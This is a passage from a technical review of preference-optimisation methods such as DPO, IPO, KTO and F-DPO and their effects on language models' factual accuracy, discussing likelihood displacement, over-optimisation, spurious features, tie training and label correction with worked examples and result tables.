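Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this happens even in the simplest setting. They asked three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to say, in a single token, whether they agreed with a statement. After SFT on the preferred replies, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. Averaged over ten prompts, the largest fall in the probability of the chosen reply ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

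They call the displacement benign or catastrophic depending on what replaces the chosen reply. When they trained LLaMA-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, mostly in favour of variants such as lower-case "yes", which they call benign. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. They call this catastrophic because "Yes" means the opposite of "No". IPO gave similar results.

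A small invented example shows how this can happen. To score a possible next token, a language model multiplies its internal state, a list of numbers, by a list of numbers that belongs to the token, and adds up the products. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis:

- "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, 2) and "Yes" is (−3, 0).
- The model's state starts at (1, −1), so the scores are 2 for "No", 1 for "Never" and −3 for "Yes".
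- To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state along the difference between them, (0, −1), which means less emphasis.

Each unit of movement lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 2, and does not change the score of "Yes". The margin grows by 1 nat.

| Margin (nats) | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
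| 5 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| 8 | 4.7% | almost 0 | 95.3% |

The probability of the chosen reply, "No", rises at first, but then nearly all of it shifts to the opposite reply, "Yes", while DPO's loss falls throughout. IPO with τ = 0.1 would stop at a margin of 5, when "Yes" is already as likely as "No". A finite target margin can therefore limit this displacement without preventing it.

In the example, the problem arises because "No" and "Never" are similar. Their shared meaning cancels out, so training acts on the remaining difference, which has little to do with why "No" was a good reply. Razin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their analysis of real networks. For long answers, they compare the model's internal states over the whole of each answer. The more similar the two answers are by this measure, the more probability the chosen one tends to lose. The measure also identified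 the pairs that contributed most to displacement in two general preference datasets.

Displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability during training, is likely with factuality pairs. Two biographies of the same person by the same model usually share much of their content and phrasing, and the preference between them may rest on a single false claim. The probability that the chosen biography loses could go to more accurate or less accurate biographies. DPO raised the biography scores of both models in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, so any displacement there did not mainly favour false biographies.

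Displacement has done clear harm elsewhere. When Razin and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to prefer one refusal of an unsafe request over another answer, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers, as CPO does, counters displacement, but removing the pairs with the most similar answers worked better in this test.

Ma, Shi and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). They note that DPO's gradient with respect to an answer's probability is larger for the less probable answer. If the chosen answer has a probability of 4% and the rejected one 1%, the gradient is four times as large for the rejected one. They argue that DPO therefore mainly lowers the probability of rejected answers, which raises the probability of answers outside the dataset.

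But the two gradients are equal when taken with respect to log-probabilities, so the imbalance depends partly on the choice of scale. Ma and colleagues also assume that updates to different answers hardly overlap, whereas Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to this overlap. Razin and colleagues' account has stronger support because it correctly identifies which pairs cause the most displacement.

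### Performance that peaks and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tracks performance during training with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The paper calls the hinge loss SLiC, but its version includes a reference model, so it is hinge-loss DPO. Models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each loss. At five points during a single pass through the data, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

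With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved further from the reference model, a pattern known as over-optimisation. When β was low, most runs with the largest model did best within the first quarter of the pass through the data and then got worse. Repetition cannot explain this decline, because the model had not seen any preference pair twice by then.

A curve that researchers had earlier found for reinforcement learning with a reward model also fitted these results:

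win rate = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and moving further from the reference model makes the model worse. Over-optimisation therefore occurred even without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

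IPO did better than DPO and the hinge loss, as Azar and colleagues' theory predicts. It generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. The hinge loss did only about as well as DPO, so ceasing to increase the margin beyond a finite value was not enough by itself to improve on DPO. IPO may have done better because it also reduces margins that overshoot its target, which the hinge loss does not do.

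Rafailov and colleagues also found that the win rate in these experiments improved at first as the chosen summaries became less probable, and declined only after a certain point. Some fall in probability is expected mathematically. If the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes, the average change in their log-probability is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so any real change in the model lowers their probability on average. A modest fall in the probability of chosen answers is therefore not a sign that training has failed.

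The usual training statistics did not show the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so developers have to generate answers and score them to know when to stop training. These results concern general summary quality, and factual accuracy could peak earlier or later.

### Long training on questions about articles

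Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment measures factual recall directly, and its preference set is about 19 times as large as Yuan and colleagues'. The test questions come from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test on long articles. Before preference training, training on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the articles had raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 41.24% to 56.21%. The preference training was meant to help the model recall more of what it had stored.

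GPT-5-mini wrote 26,291 new questions that each required the model to combine facts from two passages. Every question had a multiple-choice and a free-text version, which made 52,582 pairs. Training made one pass through these pairs, mixed with 43,835 general preference pairs to reduce forgetting. In the test, the model answered each question eight times, and the score came from one answer drawn at random from those in the required format.

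| Training (learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷) | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Change (points) | Final answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.01% | 54.64% | −1.37 | 97.1% |
| KTO | 56.05% | 54.47% | −1.58 | 100.0% |
| IPO | 55.68% | 45.98% | −9.70 | 54.8% |

The loss designed to prevent over-fitting lost the most accuracy. There was also no early gain of the kind seen in the summarisation runs.

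The falls for DPO and KTO are too small to be strong evidence of over-fitting. The best score is the highest of several checkpoints, so the final score can't exceed it, and chance alone would produce a small fall. Each loss was run only once, but IPO's fall of 9.7 points is much larger than the 1.75-point standard deviation between seeds that Yamamoto and Kawahara measured for their own method.

Even so, the result is weak evidence against IPO as Azar and colleagues defined it, because this run used the version averaged over tokens. In that version, the pull back towards the reference model may never have taken effect, and without that pull IPO could well over-fit more than DPO.

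IPO's final model also followed format instructions less often, with 54.8% of its answers in the required form, compared with 95.4% before preference training. The accuracy score covers only answers in that form. Across all answers, roughly 25% were both in the required form and correct, down from about 54%. Some of the damage was therefore to the model's general behaviour rather than to its knowledge of the articles.

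The learning rate had a large effect on how much accuracy DPO lost:

| DPO learning rate | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 52.77% | 47.01% | −5.76 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.01% | 54.64% | −1.37 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.53% | 56.27% | −0.26 |

Accuracy also fell sharply with the other losses at the highest learning rate. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the cause is the total amount of training, which they measure as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. On this view, stopping early and lowering the learning rate are interchangeable.

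The reported figures suggest that small steps and early stopping are not fully interchangeable. Training on a quarter of the pairs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gives the same product of learning rate and number of pairs as training on all of them at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, but DPO scored 52.77% in the first case and 56.27% in the second. The 3.5-point gap favours small steps, though it could still be chance, since each setting was run with one seed.

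Most of the rejected answers in the preference pairs were factually correct, so longer training also meant more training against true statements. This complicates any conclusion about over-fitting, because a model could lose accuracy by learning the preferences in the pairs, without over-fitting to them.

### More pairs and worse short answers

Yuan and colleagues tested how the size of the preference set affects results by training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on different numbers of biography pairs. As the number of pairs grew, the scores for biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off, while the short-answer score fell steeply. They conclude that a moderate number of pairs is enough and that adding more can make results worse.

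This differs from the usual pattern of over-fitting to a small set. More data normally reduces over-fitting, because the model has more examples to fit and is less likely to memorise each one. The first sign of over-fitting to particular biographies should also be lower scores on biographies of new people, but those scores levelled off.

The amount of training may explain part of the decline. If every model went through its pairs three times, as in the main experiment, ten times as many pairs also meant ten times as many updates. Isolating the effect of the number of pairs would require holding the number of updates constant. The effect would also depend on whether the extra pairs came from biographies of new people or from more biographies of the same people, which would add much less information.

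Training on biographies may also have changed the wording or length of the model's short answers, which can lower its score on this test even without any loss of factual knowledge.

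## Why gains in one domain fail to appear in others

After DPO training on biography pairs, LLaMA-3 wrote more accurate biographies but became worse at correcting false premises and answering short questions. Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations. Under-alignment means training changed the model too little, so it answers new kinds of question almost as before. Over-alignment means the model learned features of the chosen biographies unrelated to accuracy, which now affect its other answers. Asked about Albert Einstein's contributions, an under-aligned model would give nearly the same answer as before training, while an over-aligned one might vaguely praise his insights without naming any discoveries.

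If under-alignment is the cause, answers to new questions and their scores should hardly change, and training that conveys more about individual facts should help. If over-alignment is the cause, answers should change noticeably, and more training on the same pairs should make things worse. Developers would then need to remove irrelevant differences from the pairs or change how the model learns from them.

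### Counting shifted tokens

Yuan and colleagues tried to decide between the explanations by measuring how much the model's word choices had changed:

1. The trained model answers a prompt.
2. At each position, the researchers note where the token it wrote ranks among all the tokens it could have written.
3. They give the original model the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, and note where it ranks that token.
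4. They count the token as shifted if the trained model ranks it higher than the original model does.

Suppose the trained model writes that an actor was born in 1962. If it ranks "1962" first and the original model ranked it third, the token has shifted by two ranks. A token that both models rank first has not shifted, even if its probability rose from 40% to 90%.

Yuan and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA-2 with the biographies and FAVA's open-ended requests. After DPO, shifted tokens were almost three times as common in the biographies. They conclude that the model's behaviour changed far less on new kinds of prompt, and that this under-alignment is the main reason for poor transfer.

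### What a low count can miss

The test covers LLaMA-2 on FAVA, where all five objectives slightly raised the score, so there was no loss to explain. The large losses came from LLaMA-3 on false-premise questions, where nobody counted shifted tokens. DPO reduced its correct answers there from 786 to 531 out of 948, and the hinge loss reduced them to 448. At least 255 answers therefore went from right to wrong after DPO, a larger change in behaviour than under-alignment predicts. Under-alignment remains a reasonable explanation for FAVA, where scores moved little.

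A few shifted tokens can also change a whole answer. Suppose a user's question contains a false premise, and the original model would begin its reply with "Actually", while the trained model begins with "Einstein won the 1922 prize for". The first word shifts, and perhaps the year. After that, the false premise is already part of the reply, so the original model may predict the same tokens as the trained model. Only one or two tokens in a hundred would count as shifted, although the original model corrects the user and the trained model does not.

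Earlier work by Yuan and colleagues shows that a small change inside a model can improve its accuracy on questions with false premises. They found that some attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, interfere with recall when a question contains a false detail. Restraining about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%.

Replacing "famous" with "renowned" also adds as much to the count as correcting a date, so the many shifted tokens in biographies could reflect better facts, a different style or both. Over-alignment could also produce a low count on open-ended prompts if the irrelevant feature affected only a few words in each answer.

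A more direct test would compare LLaMA-3's false-premise answers before and after training and sort the new errors by type. If most are fluent, direct answers that accept the premise, the next step would be to retrain on pairs matched for style and length. The losses should shrink if over-alignment caused them. If the cause was under-alignment, matching should make little difference, and most of the errors should be ones the original model already made.

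Two other experiments by Yuan and colleagues are hard to explain if the model had learned too little from its training pairs. In the first, LLaMA-2's short-answer score fell steeply as the number of biography pairs increased. In the second, they trained LLaMA-2 on equal-sized sets of pairs with small, medium and large differences in factuality score. The medium set, with differences of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, did best outside the training task. If the model had learned too little about accuracy, the pairs with the largest differences should have helped most. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that scores based on an outside source may not match the knowledge stored in the model.

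### Pairs about single facts

Yuan and colleagues' remedy follows from their diagnosis. Two biographies can differ in dozens of claims, and a single label does not identify the wrong ones. They therefore added "atomic preferences", pairs that each concern one fact:

1. ChatGPT splits both biographies in every pair into atomic facts.
2. The model due for training judges each fact true or false several times, at temperature 1.
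3. The researchers keep the facts that it judges correctly some of the time but not always, which they call potentially known.
4. The true-or-false question becomes the prompt, a correct verdict becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect one becomes the rejected answer.

This gave 2,063 extra pairs for each model. The control was another set of extra pairs, built from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The control questions concerned people in the training data, and the model sometimes answered them correctly and sometimes did not. The control pairs differed from the atomic pairs mainly in the source of the facts and the form of the question.

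Each cell of the table has two percentage scores, the first for biography pairs plus trivia pairs and the second for biography pairs plus atomic pairs. KTO is again the paired version.

| Model and objective | Biographies | Open-ended (FAVA) | False-premise | Short-answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-2** | | | | | |
| DPO | 87.45 / 88.08 | 64.66 / 63.66 | 29.22 / 39.03 | 71.62 / 69.56 | 63.24 / 65.08 |
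| Hinge-loss DPO | 87.59 / 89.06 | 63.23 / 65.11 | 22.15 / 39.13 | 73.18 / 67.57 | 61.54 / 65.22 |
| IPO | 85.55 / 88.17 | 63.25 / 65.84 | 11.29 / 30.49 | 70.93 / 72.58 | 57.75 / 64.27 |
| KTO | 85.34 / 84.62 | 60.79 / 63.98 | 21.84 / 40.40 | 70.30 / 60.52 | 59.57 / 62.38 |
| CPO | 89.42 / 89.54 | 64.92 / 65.91 | 30.70 / 30.59 | 72.92 / 70.81 | 64.49 / 64.21 |
| **LLaMA-3** | | | | | |
| DPO | 91.79 / 90.69 | 71.68 / 69.49 | 50.21 / 67.30 | 77.90 / 77.27 | 72.90 / 76.19 |
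| Hinge-loss DPO | 90.09 / 88.11 | 69.67 / 69.40 | 37.45 / 71.20 | 80.18 / 80.23 | 69.35 / 77.23 |
| IPO | 85.55 / 84.75 | 67.32 / 65.27 | 81.22 / 95.99 | 81.11 / 72.53 | 78.80 / 79.63 |
| KTO | 85.06 / 84.86 | 65.35 / 64.73 | 48.73 / 96.80 | 82.44 / 77.35 | 70.40 / 80.93 |
| CPO | 91.04 / 90.22 | 69.40 / 69.58 | 56.54 / 92.41 | 79.47 / 75.42 | 74.11 / 81.91 |

The 85.55% biography score reported for LLaMA-3 with the IPO control was probably copied by mistake from LLaMA-2. It is reported with 28.77 correct facts per biography, which is typical of LLaMA-2 and well below the 33 to 37 of the other LLaMA-3 runs.

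On LLaMA-3, atomic pairs raised false-premise accuracy under every objective compared with biography pairs alone, but by very different amounts. KTO reached 96.80% and DPO 67.30%. KTO, IPO and CPO ended above the untrained model's 82.91%, while DPO and the hinge loss remained below it. On LLaMA-2, false-premise accuracy fell under three of the five objectives and rose by about 3 points under the other two.

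Compared with biography pairs alone, adding atomic pairs raised the four-test average by 1.4 points on LLaMA-2 and 6.8 on LLaMA-3. False-premise questions account for about four-fifths of the LLaMA-3 gain. On open-ended prompts, where Yuan and colleagues had diagnosed under-alignment, atomic pairs raised LLaMA-2's scores by 1.3 to 3.6 points but lowered LLaMA-3's by 1.5 to 4.5. Most of these open-ended changes are small enough to be due to chance.

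The control results make it hard to attribute the gains to a general awareness of individual facts. Trivia pairs also concern single facts that the model has only partly learned, yet in all ten runs they lowered false-premise accuracy, by 3 to 26 points, and raised short-answer scores, by 5 to 25 points. Trivia pairs resemble the short-answer test, while atomic pairs, in which the model judges a statement, resemble the false-premise test more closely. A simpler explanation is that each set of extra pairs mainly helped with the kind of question it resembled.

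That reading does not rule out over-alignment. True-or-false verdicts share few stylistic features with biographies, so adding them may have weakened whatever irrelevant patterns the model learned from the biography pairs. A control with true-or-false questions about unrelated subjects would help separate the effect of the question's form from the effect of the facts.

### Adapting to the target domain

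If training helps mainly on questions like the training prompts, the choice of prompts should matter more than the choice of loss. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines this for DPO, KTO, ORPO and two reinforcement learning methods, but it measures summarisation, helpfulness and safety, not factuality.

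One study trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on human preferences from a source domain and tested them on that domain and a target domain. The three shifts were from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from an engineering forum to a cooking forum, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. For summaries and forum answers, the score is the percentage of cases in which GPT-5-nano chose the model's text over a human-written reference. The gap is the source score minus the target score.

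The table gives the summarisation results for Llama-3.1-8B. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that uses scores from a reward model to compare each new answer with others to the same prompt. The preference methods in the first three score columns were applied after SFT on Reddit summaries.

| Training | Reddit (source) | News (target) | Gap | News, after training on news pairs instead |
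|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – |
| SFT only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 83.37 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 78.50 |
| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 83.01 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 82.38 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 80.19 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods trained on a fixed set of pairs specialise too much in the source domain, Reddit, while GRPO resists this. But the gap between Reddit and news scores is a poor measure of transfer. The untrained model already had a gap of 29 points, and DPO's was only 3 points larger. DPO gained 30 points over SFT on Reddit and 22 on news, so most of its improvement transferred. GRPO's gap was small because it scored much lower than DPO on Reddit and almost the same on news.

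The evidence for adapting to the target domain is stronger. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write summaries of news articles. They used these as the chosen answers and the original human-written summaries as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, the five methods in the table scored between 78% and 83% on news, compared with 35% to 59% after training on Reddit. SFT on the larger model's summaries, without preference training, did best.

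Part of that gain could come from learning to imitate a stronger model. A control experiment tested this by training on summaries of Reddit posts written by the same larger model. DPO then scored 62.88% on news, 15.6 points below its score with news pairs, so most of the benefit came from matching the domain. The number of news pairs mattered little, since KTO scored 84.38% and DPO 77.08% with a tenth of them.

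The adapted models also copied the larger model's writing patterns. About 10% of their summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries, and the judge model did not penalise it. Researchers studying factuality with models trained on a larger model's answers would need to check for the same problem.

The objective mattered more in one of the safety tests. After SFT on safe answers from the larger model, OLMo-3-7B gave safe replies to 95.64% of the violence prompts. Adding DPO lowered that rate to 63.14%, while adding KTO or ORPO kept it above 95%. The methods used different learning rates, 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for KTO, so the differences in their results may not come from the loss alone.

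### How irrelevant features enter the model

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how over-alignment could arise. They assume that a model scores an answer by taking a weighted sum of the answer's features. Some features, such as accuracy, determine which answer is better. Others, such as brevity, do not, but may still differ between chosen and rejected answers. Under this assumption, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between the two answers in each pair.

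At the start of training, every pair has equal influence, so the first update changes each feature's weight in proportion to μ, the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen biographies are shorter on average, the first update favours brevity. The first updates under the hinge loss and IPO have the same direction.

The early preference for brevity could still disappear later in training. To find out, Moya and colleagues approximate the loss for small margins and solve for the weights at which training settles. With one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1, the change in the irrelevant feature's weight is

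w = (2/β)(μ_s − ρμ_c)/(1 − ρ²)

Here μ_c and μ_s are the average differences in the relevant and irrelevant features, and ρ is the average product of the two differences. The formula contains two effects:

- Mean bias comes from μ_s. Suppose accuracy favours the chosen answer by 0.5 on average, brevity favours it by 0.4, and ρ is 0.2. Brevity then gets 71% as much weight as accuracy.
- Correlation leakage comes from ρ. If chosen answers are no shorter on average but ρ is still 0.2, brevity gets a small negative weight, so the model learns to prefer longer answers.

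Moya and colleagues prove that the irrelevant weight is nonzero except in special cases. In one important special case, when ρ is 0.8 in the first example, the two effects cancel because the difference in brevity is exactly what the difference in accuracy would predict. Brevity gets weight only if it helps to predict the winner beyond what accuracy already predicts. It could often do so in a language model, because the model may represent accuracy poorly but can easily track length.

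Adding more pairs from the same source does not remove the irrelevant weight, which depends on the averages rather than the number of pairs. In a test with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues reversed the correlation between the irrelevant features and the better answer. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to their LessWrong post, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*. The theory predicts such a plateau, so it does not by itself explain why LLaMA-2's short-answer score kept falling as Yuan and colleagues added pairs.

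It is also unclear which irrelevant feature the biography pairs might have taught. Brevity seems unlikely, because LLaMA-3's biographies contained about 39 facts both before and after DPO. The pairs may have taught the model to accept questions as asked, since a request for a biography of a real person has no false premise and the model is never rewarded for disputing the prompt. That could explain LLaMA-3's losses on false-premise questions, but LLaMA-2 improved after training on the same kind of pairs.

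### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose to reduce irrelevant weights by adding ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features. The developer picks the "chosen" answer in each tie at random and trains with the ordinary DPO loss. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss for a tie is

½ log(1 + exp(−βm)) + ½ log(1 + exp(βm))

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the margin m is zero. The relevant features are equal in both answers, so training can bring the margin towards zero only by reducing the weight on the features that differ. Ties alone would not teach the model what makes an answer good, so the developer still needs ordinary pairs.

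In the simplest version of the theory, ties shrink the irrelevant weights to at most this fraction of their former size:

αλ/(αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ measures how much the irrelevant features vary within ordinary pairs, and σ² measures how much they vary within ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and the irrelevant features vary five times as much within ties as within ordinary pairs, the weights fall to 32%.

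Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the right choice, but irrelevant features, such as the building's age and lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data.

| Training pairs | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
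| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus ties with weak irrelevant contrasts | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus ties with strong irrelevant contrasts | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained on ties saw more data overall. But the two kinds of tie came in equal numbers and gave different results, so the amount of data cannot explain the whole improvement. In-domain tests miss the problem because, as the first column shows, the model trained on ordinary pairs scored as well as the others until the correlation changed.

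A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore run ordinary DPO training first and then pick the ties with the largest margins in either direction. With 500 ties, this raised accuracy under a reversed correlation to 92.1% on a similar hotel task, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random. In a second task, safe answers usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

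Ties also require someone to judge that two answers are equally good. In the discussion under their LessWrong post, Moya and colleagues accept that the method cannot correct errors in the best judgement available. A fact-checker that is too lenient towards vague claims will wrongly rate a vague biography and a precise one as equal, and training on that tie could weaken a preference for precision that the developer wants to keep. Yamamoto and Kawahara also use a judge, but they use it to find pairs in existing data that differ only in style, and then reverse the labels of those pairs instead of randomising them.

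Factuality researchers discard pairs of biographies with equal scores, which could serve as ties. These ties are only approximate, because two biographies that are each 80% accurate may contain different errors, but the hotel experiment also used approximate ties. Keeping the discarded pairs, with random labels, would test with little extra work whether irrelevant features cause the losses on false-premise and short-answer questions.

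## True rejected answers and false preferred ones

At the first step of training, all five losses raise the log-probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, provided KTO takes its good and bad labels from the same pairs. None of the losses depends on whether an answer is true, so they all make a correct answer less probable if it was rejected and a wrong answer more probable if it was chosen.

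Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment on recalling articles suggests how much it can matter when correct answers are labelled as rejected. DPO, IPO and KTO all failed to beat the starting model's 56.21%. When the researchers kept the pairs and learning rate but reversed the labels wherever the rejected answer was correct, the best score rose to 59.17%.

### True answers marked rejected

Using the model's own answers as the rejected ones works well if the model is usually wrong, but in that experiment about two-thirds of the model's answers were correct. One question is about how a character called Charlie responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The chosen answer (76 words) and the rejected answer (116 words) have the same conclusion, that the building's grandeur seems hollow to him without living people. Training on this pair teaches the model to write like the reference answer and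 makes a correct answer less probable.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's remedy, style-debiased DPO, has three steps:

1. A judge model scores how well each rejected answer agrees with the facts, from 0 to 1.
2. If the score is below 0.5, the rejected answer counts as wrong and the pair gets the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(βm), where m is the margin.
3. Otherwise the two answers differ only in style. The labels are swapped and the loss is −w log σ(−βm), with w = p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong.

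The weight w makes the effects of style cancel. Suppose two of five pairs have a wrong rejected answer and the other three differ only in style, so p = 0.4 and w = 2/3. Each pair pushes the model one unit towards the style of the chosen answers, and each of the two factual pairs also pushes it one unit towards the correct facts.

| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total push on style | Total push on facts |
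|---|---|---|
| Train on them as usual (DPO) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Leave them out | 2 | 2 |
| Swap their labels, with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

Leaving out the style-only pairs is not enough, because the factual pairs differ in style too. Labelling the style-only pairs at random, as in tie training, would also leave an average initial push of 2 on style.

The cancellation is exact only for the average gradient at the start of training, and only if style contributes equally to every pair. It also depends on the judge. When GPT-5-mini compared the two answers without seeing the article, it rated about 11% of the rejected answers wrong, which gives a weight of 0.12. With the article, it rated 33% wrong, which gives a weight of 0.5.

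At the same learning rate, ordinary DPO trained only on pairs with a wrong rejected answer scored 56.13%, about the same as the starting model. Reversing the pairs with a correct rejected answer therefore helped more than removing them. Length was part of the original problem, since the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs. SamPO, a version of DPO that counts an equal number of tokens from each answer, scored 57.32%.

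The size of the gain is uncertain. The 59.17% comes from the best checkpoint of a single run. Over three random seeds, the best checkpoints averaged 58.55%, but the final ones averaged 56.83%, and one final checkpoint scored below the starting model.

### Updating facts that change over time

The gains were much larger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. The questions cover both the old and the new fact, with and without the period named. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained each model first on synthetic text about 8,819 such changes and then on preference pairs (387,287 for Llama). They then asked 35,276 questions.

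| Model | Share of rejected answers that were wrong (p) | Accuracy before preference training | After DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.148 | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 0.734 | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

DPO lowered accuracy by 0.359 on Qwen3, where 87% of the rejected answers were correct, but by only 0.011 on Gemma4, where 27% were correct. This is consistent with DPO training the models against true answers. But the share of correct rejected answers cannot be the only cause, because Llama's share was almost the same as Qwen3's and its accuracy fell less than half as much. DPO also failed to improve Gemma4, even though most of its rejected answers were wrong.

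On Llama, the average answer grew from 6 words to 272, which suggests that the effects of style did not cancel throughout training. Reversing most of the pairs trained the model towards its own longer answers, so some of the gain may come from recalling more before answering. Longer answers cannot explain the result on Gemma4, where the average was 10 words both before and after training.

Much of Llama's extra length was repetition. All the reference answers ended the same way, so reversing most of the pairs made the model less likely to stop. Yamamoto and Kawahara reduced the problem by excluding the end-of-answer token from the loss, but 18% of Llama's answers on AToKE still exceeded 1,000 words. In a sample of these, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two others.

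The AToKE results come from one seed per model, and GPT-5-mini both labelled the pairs and graded the test. Even so, the differences on Llama and Qwen3 are far larger than any difference between DPO, IPO and KTO in the article experiment. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not run IPO or KTO on AToKE.

### False answers marked chosen

The opposite error is common in general preference data. Asked for the capital of Australia, a rater might prefer a fluent answer that names Sydney to a bare "Canberra". Chaduvula and colleagues propose a remedy, factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. GPT-4o-mini first labels every answer as factual or hallucinated, and F-DPO then makes two changes.

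The first change is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and rejected labels when the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. Pairs in which both answers are factual or both are hallucinated keep their original labels.

The second change adds a factuality margin, λ, to pairs with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one. Their loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−β(m − λ)))

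Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, the push on a pair that differs in factuality starts at 0.1 per nat, twice DPO's. When the margin reaches 50 nats, the push is still 0.099, while DPO's has fallen to 0.0007. These pairs therefore keep changing the model long after the others have almost stopped doing so.

The 45,000 training pairs were built from a public preference dataset and from correct answers that a model had rewritten to include errors. The table shows the hallucination rate on held-out prompts, measured as the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10.

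| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO + flipping | DPO + factuality margin | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | – | – | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
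| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | – | – | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, but only the increases for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are larger than chance variation in the test questions would usually produce. Every rate is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 answers, so the increase for Qwen2.5-14B would be only four answers.

Chaduvula and colleagues tested label flipping separately in five models, without changing the loss, and it lowered the hallucination rate in all of them. In four of these models, the factuality margin lowered the rate more than flipping did. The loss can therefore matter a great deal when it uses information about which answers are true. F-DPO had the best or nearly the best results in six models, but Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more after F-DPO training than before it.

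These results need caution because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, but they did not measure only factuality. When a user asked for help breaking a government agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the DPO model's compliant answer a factuality score of 1 because it promoted illegal acts, and gave F-DPO's refusal a 9. Some of the reported reduction in hallucinations may therefore come from more refusals.

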